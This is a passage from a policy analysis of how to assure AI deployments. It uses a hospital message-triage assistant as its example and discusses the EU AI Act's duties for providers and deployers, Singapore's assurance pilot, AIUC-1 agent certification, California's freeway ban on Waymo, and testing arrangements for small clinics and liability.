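Following this table strictly would make the assistant almost impossible to maintain, because a silent trial takes at least 50 days and OpenAI released new models more often than that in the autumn of 2026. The hospital should rent a fixed version, collect small improvements, and test them together two or three times a year. When a change cannot wait, such as a repair to a security flaw, the hospital can install it the same day and have nurses open every message within the hour until the new configuration passes its own trial.

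## Who could supply the evidence, and for how many deployments

The hospital's safety case would take months of work and cover only one assistant. A great many applications run on a popular frontier model, and nobody keeps a full list of them. Deployers can't inspect the model they rent, and the developer can't see the workplaces where people use it. Assessing every deployment at the depth described for the hospital would therefore be impossible, but most deployments don't need that depth, and deployers could share much of the evidence for those that do.

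### What the developer and the deployer each know

| Evidence | Who has it | Why the other side can't produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's test results, known failure modes and planned updates | Developer | The hospital sees only the model's answers |
| Serious incidents at other customers | Developer, if customers report them | Each hospital sees only its own |
| The instructions, filters and record search | Hospital | The developer doesn't know which records the search omits |
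| Which "routine" messages turned out to be urgent | Hospital | Finding out requires patients' records |
| How often nurses catch errors | Hospital | It depends on the hospital's staff and their workload |

There are often other companies between the developer and the deployer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models. A company that builds on Copilot may have no contract with OpenAI. It may not know all the suppliers behind a product, and those suppliers may not know that anyone is using their work for something dangerous.

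Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts, with each company asking its own supplier. This is practical, but a warning can get lost between any two companies, as one about Estonia's identity cards did before it reached the government.

Schnurr also suggests different channels for different information. A developer can publish a general description of its model, as long as it names the version. It can give performance figures to a customer under a confidentiality agreement. If the information is too sensitive even for that, such as details of an unrepaired security weakness, a regulator or a trusted third party could examine it and tell the customer whether the developer has dealt with the problem.

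### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's rules for high-risk systems divide responsibilities between a system's provider and its deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data they control are relevant and representative enough. If they have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 does not require deployers to measure a system's error rate on their own cases before they start using it.

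A deployer takes on the provider's heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then help. Since the July 2026 amendment, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* has listed this help as including, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This is much of what the hospital would want from its developer.

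The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. But datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reports that the Commission would disregard a line to that effect in the small print if the company's marketing promoted high-risk uses. Under a separate rule, companies that supply a model or another component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help they will give. That rule has no explicit opt-out, although Schnurr thinks it should have one.

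*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a retailer buys software to rank applicants for shop jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, that is probably a substantial modification. It is harder to say whether it would be one if the retailer lowered the cut-off for its shortlist, or if the supplier replaced the underlying model with a newer version.

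The number of new assessments needed depends partly on how many changes the provider anticipated in its first one. A provider that anticipates many changes will need fewer new assessments, but it should have tested the whole range it claims to cover. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that if a customer fine-tunes a general-purpose model without creating what the law regards as a new model, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines make clear who must ensure that the change complies.

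### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore has tried the kind of testing that these rules leave vague. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, began pairing specialist testing firms with organisations that had built applications on language models. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 deployers and 16 testers. An outside firm had to test each application, not just the model inside it, and had to run technical tests rather than check whether the deployer followed procedures. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport's chatbot and a bank's email writer. Twelve of the 17 were for staff of the deployers or their clients, and most had a person checking the output.

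Many of the tests took the two teams a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. At that rate, testing the assistants at 400 hospitals would take about 13 to 25 people working for a year, which a health ministry could afford. Testing 100,000 deployments in a year would take between 3,000 and 6,000 people, who would have to repeat some of the work whenever a configuration changed.

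Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, far fewer than the roughly 15,000 messages the hospital needs. The pilot's hours are therefore closer to the time needed to find obvious faults than to the time needed to build a safety case.

The most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding or creating suitable test data. Ready-made tests of language models were rarely useful, except for checking whether an application produced offensive or harmful content. Even Changi General Hospital, which had historical records for its summarising tool, needed people to relabel some of them before a computer could score the results. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing in five cases, and five testers had technical trouble connecting to the application. Four couldn't see enough of what happened between the input and the answer, and four struggled to get enough of the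 experts' time.

At Changi, the tester Softserve was able to test the tool's intermediate steps as well as its final output. The tool extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up according to medical guidelines. Softserve first compared the final summary with an expert's version. It then checked the extracted facts and used ordinary software to run them through the guidelines' decision tree and see which recommendation they implied. If a summary is wrong, these extra tests show whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. They also matter because a general score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong number of polyps could make an otherwise excellent summary of a colonoscopy report useless.

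The organisers chose not to see the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. The pilot therefore does not show how many applications failed or whether testing made any of them safer.

Participants asked for common standards and a way to accredit testers, with good reason, since a hospital that hires a tester may not be able to spot errors in the tester's statistics. For example, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. A founder of one testing firm writes in a guest article in the report that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

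### Ways to reduce the work

Many deployments need very little assessment. If a furniture shop's chatbot recommends the wrong sofa, the customer can return it. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) advises evaluators to identify a system's risks before deciding how much testing it needs. The EU's category of high-risk systems is based on the same idea.

The way people use a system can change after someone has classified its risk. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Staff in the personnel department start using it to summarise CVs, and then to compare candidates. Because the company never bought a recruitment tool, nobody assessed the assistant as one. Deployers and their suppliers also have an interest in calling a use low-risk.

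Hospitals could also share a reference configuration, a complete setup that somebody has tested thoroughly and published with its limits. The limits might specify the model version, the instructions, the record system and the details its search must return. They might also restrict the assistant to adult patients whose messages a nurse reads within a stated time. A hospital within those limits could use the shared results and check only that its own setup matches. If a full study took 1,000 hours and a local check took 20, five reference configurations serving 400 hospitals would take 13,000 hours in total, compared with 400,000 for a full study at each hospital.

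But two hospitals with identical settings can still have different patients and records. The health systems that tested Epic's revised sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds. The local check should therefore include a short silent trial. Hospitals will also want to change the reference configuration, and if the limits on changes are too narrow, few hospitals may use it, just as few customers ran the certified version of Windows 2000.

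Assessors can save more time by reusing evidence for parts that stay the same, as American agencies do with inherited security controls. EU product rules also let a manufacturer that modifies a product skip the tests for aspects that the change does not affect, but someone has to know which aspects those are. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first supplier then updates its system, making the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm may now work less well because it was tuned to the old estimates. Yet nobody has changed the alarm itself, and its supplier's evidence still describes it correctly.

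Automated checks would catch some of these problems. After every change, a program can rerun a deployer's saved messages through the whole system and compare the new results with the old ones. This costs little and suits small deployers, but it finds only the faults that someone thought to test for, and it can't detect that nurses have started to skim the drafts. In three of the Singapore cases, testers had trouble because the application gave different answers to the same input, so the program should run each message several times. Free-text drafts are harder to check than "urgent" or "routine" marks. Most testers in the pilot used another language model to rate such answers, and many needed human experts to check its ratings.

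Finally, a regulator could audit a random sample of deployments. If 20 of the 400 hospitals had a dangerous fault and auditors visited 40 at random, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. On average they would find two and miss the other 18. The ministry would mainly learn how common a fault is. The audits would also give every hospital a reason to keep good records, as long as the visits were unpredictable. The auditors would need a list of deployments to draw from, which the developer or the company that resells its model is best placed to supply.

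For the 400 hospitals, the most sensible plan is probably a few reference configurations, a short trial at each hospital, automated checks after every change, and perhaps 20 random audits a year.

### AIUC-1 and the certification of agents

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) explains that, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 assessment, an AIUC-1 assessment examines a specific agent deployment. The customer first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the customer close them, and runs adversarial tests on the agent for problems such as invented facts, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. An auditor then reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

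The standard also requires outside tests at least every three months for several kinds of harmful output, including high-risk advice, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. That is much more often than once a year, but a supplier could still change its agent several times between tests. LRQA, a certification company that works with AIUC, names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs among the early adopters.

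Nearly everyone who describes AIUC-1 sells a product or service. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against it, also certified Anthropic's management system. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders.

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser gives a more independent account in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also accredits the auditors, whom the customers choose. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This would give AIUC a real incentive to test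 properly if it paid the claims itself, but a much weaker one if it mainly earned commission on another insurer's policies.

The standard does not define an AI agent, so the supplier decides what the certificate covers. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditors examined, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Even a well-scoped certificate often covers the supplier's agent before customers connect it to their own documents and staff. AIUC's Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI needs independent testers, just as independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. The comparison supports outside testing, but a customer's agent may differ from the one tested, whereas a car sold to a customer is the same as the one crash-tested. The hospital would learn more from an AIUC-1 certificate for a message assistant than from the developer's ISO/IEC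 42001 certificate, but it would still need its own trial.

### Permits for driverless cars

A regulator can approve a use in one setting and forbid it in another, as California does with self-driving cars. A company needs separate permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test the cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to put them into public service. It must state the conditions its cars can handle, including the kinds of road, the speeds, the weather and the time of day, and the permit reflects those limits. In 2021, for example, the DMV let Cruise run a service in parts of San Francisco only between 10 pm and 6 am, at no more than 30 miles an hour.

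Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest driverless record. Its own analysis covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo has an interest in the result, but both the distance and the difference in injury crashes are large.

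That same month, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into zones where people were working. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections, which evidently had not solved the problem. The order took effect on 11 November and remains in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order covers both the public service and driverless testing.

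Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway driving in other states, but its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

The safety record can be accurate and the order still justified. Freeways may have contributed few of the miles, because Waymo had offered freeway driving in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, 5 of them on freeways, and that Waymo's cars had 18, 8 of them on freeways. Waymo's cars would then have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but 60% more on freeways. Crash figures also leave out incidents in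 which a car drives past a road crew without hitting anyone, and the DMV did not have to wait for a collision before acting.

A regulator could issue permits of this kind for AI medical assistants. A permit might allow an assistant to sort adults' messages on weekdays but not at weekends, when a message marked routine waits much longer. A developer's good average across all hospitals would not be a reason to leave out this restriction, and the restriction would not mean that the model was bad.

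Cars are easier to regulate in this way, however. Waymo develops the software, runs the fleet and records what each car does, so the DMV can get nearly all the evidence from one company. For the hospital's assistant, the developer and the hospital each hold part of the evidence. A robotaxi's mistakes also happen in public, where other drivers film them. Outsiders can't see a hospital message waiting in the wrong queue, so the regulator would have to require hospitals to look for such cases and report them.

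### Small deployers, confidentiality and liability

A small clinic may be unable to measure its assistant's safety even if it has the money. If it receives ten messages a day and 2% are urgent, it will need more than four years to collect 300 urgent ones. Twenty such clinics with the same configuration could collect them in 75 days. Each clinic could score its own messages and send the others only the number of urgent messages and the number missed, so no clinic would have to share patients' words. One clinic could do badly without much changing the combined figure, so each should still check its record search and its staffing. A clinic that can't do even this should probably buy a finished product from a company that takes responsibility for testing it, or keep a nurse reading every message promptly.

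The developer's secrets are a harder problem. A full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, and competitors would like to see the test methods. The EU's rules on sharing evidence protect trade secrets, so a hospital will not get everything it asks for. Schnurr reasonably proposes that the more a component affects the risk of the whole system, the more its supplier should have to disclose. By that standard, the developer of a frontier model that determines which patients can wait should have to disclose a great deal, because the model has a very large effect on the system's risk.

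Liability rules affect how much evidence anyone collects. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if their duties are unclear or excessive. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind Schnurr's paper, and they have an interest in lighter duties, but the concern is plausible. Hospitals also have a reason not to measure their miss rates, because an injured patient's lawyer could use the results against them. Courts could correct this by treating a failure to measure as carelessness. The French judgments against TÜV offer some support for this approach, since they faulted its auditors for not following up a warning sign.

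The fairest arrangement would be for each side to answer for what it controls. The developer would be responsible for serving the version named in the contract, giving notice of changes and disclosing known failures, and the hospital for its configuration, staffing and local tests. Some accidents will involve both, and the logs can then help show what each contributed. If the assistant marks the message about the swollen calf as routine, the hospital's log should show whether the record search returned the hip operation. If the search left it out, the hospital needs to fix the search. If the model received it and still marked the message as routine, the developer needs to know, because other hospitals may be using the same version.
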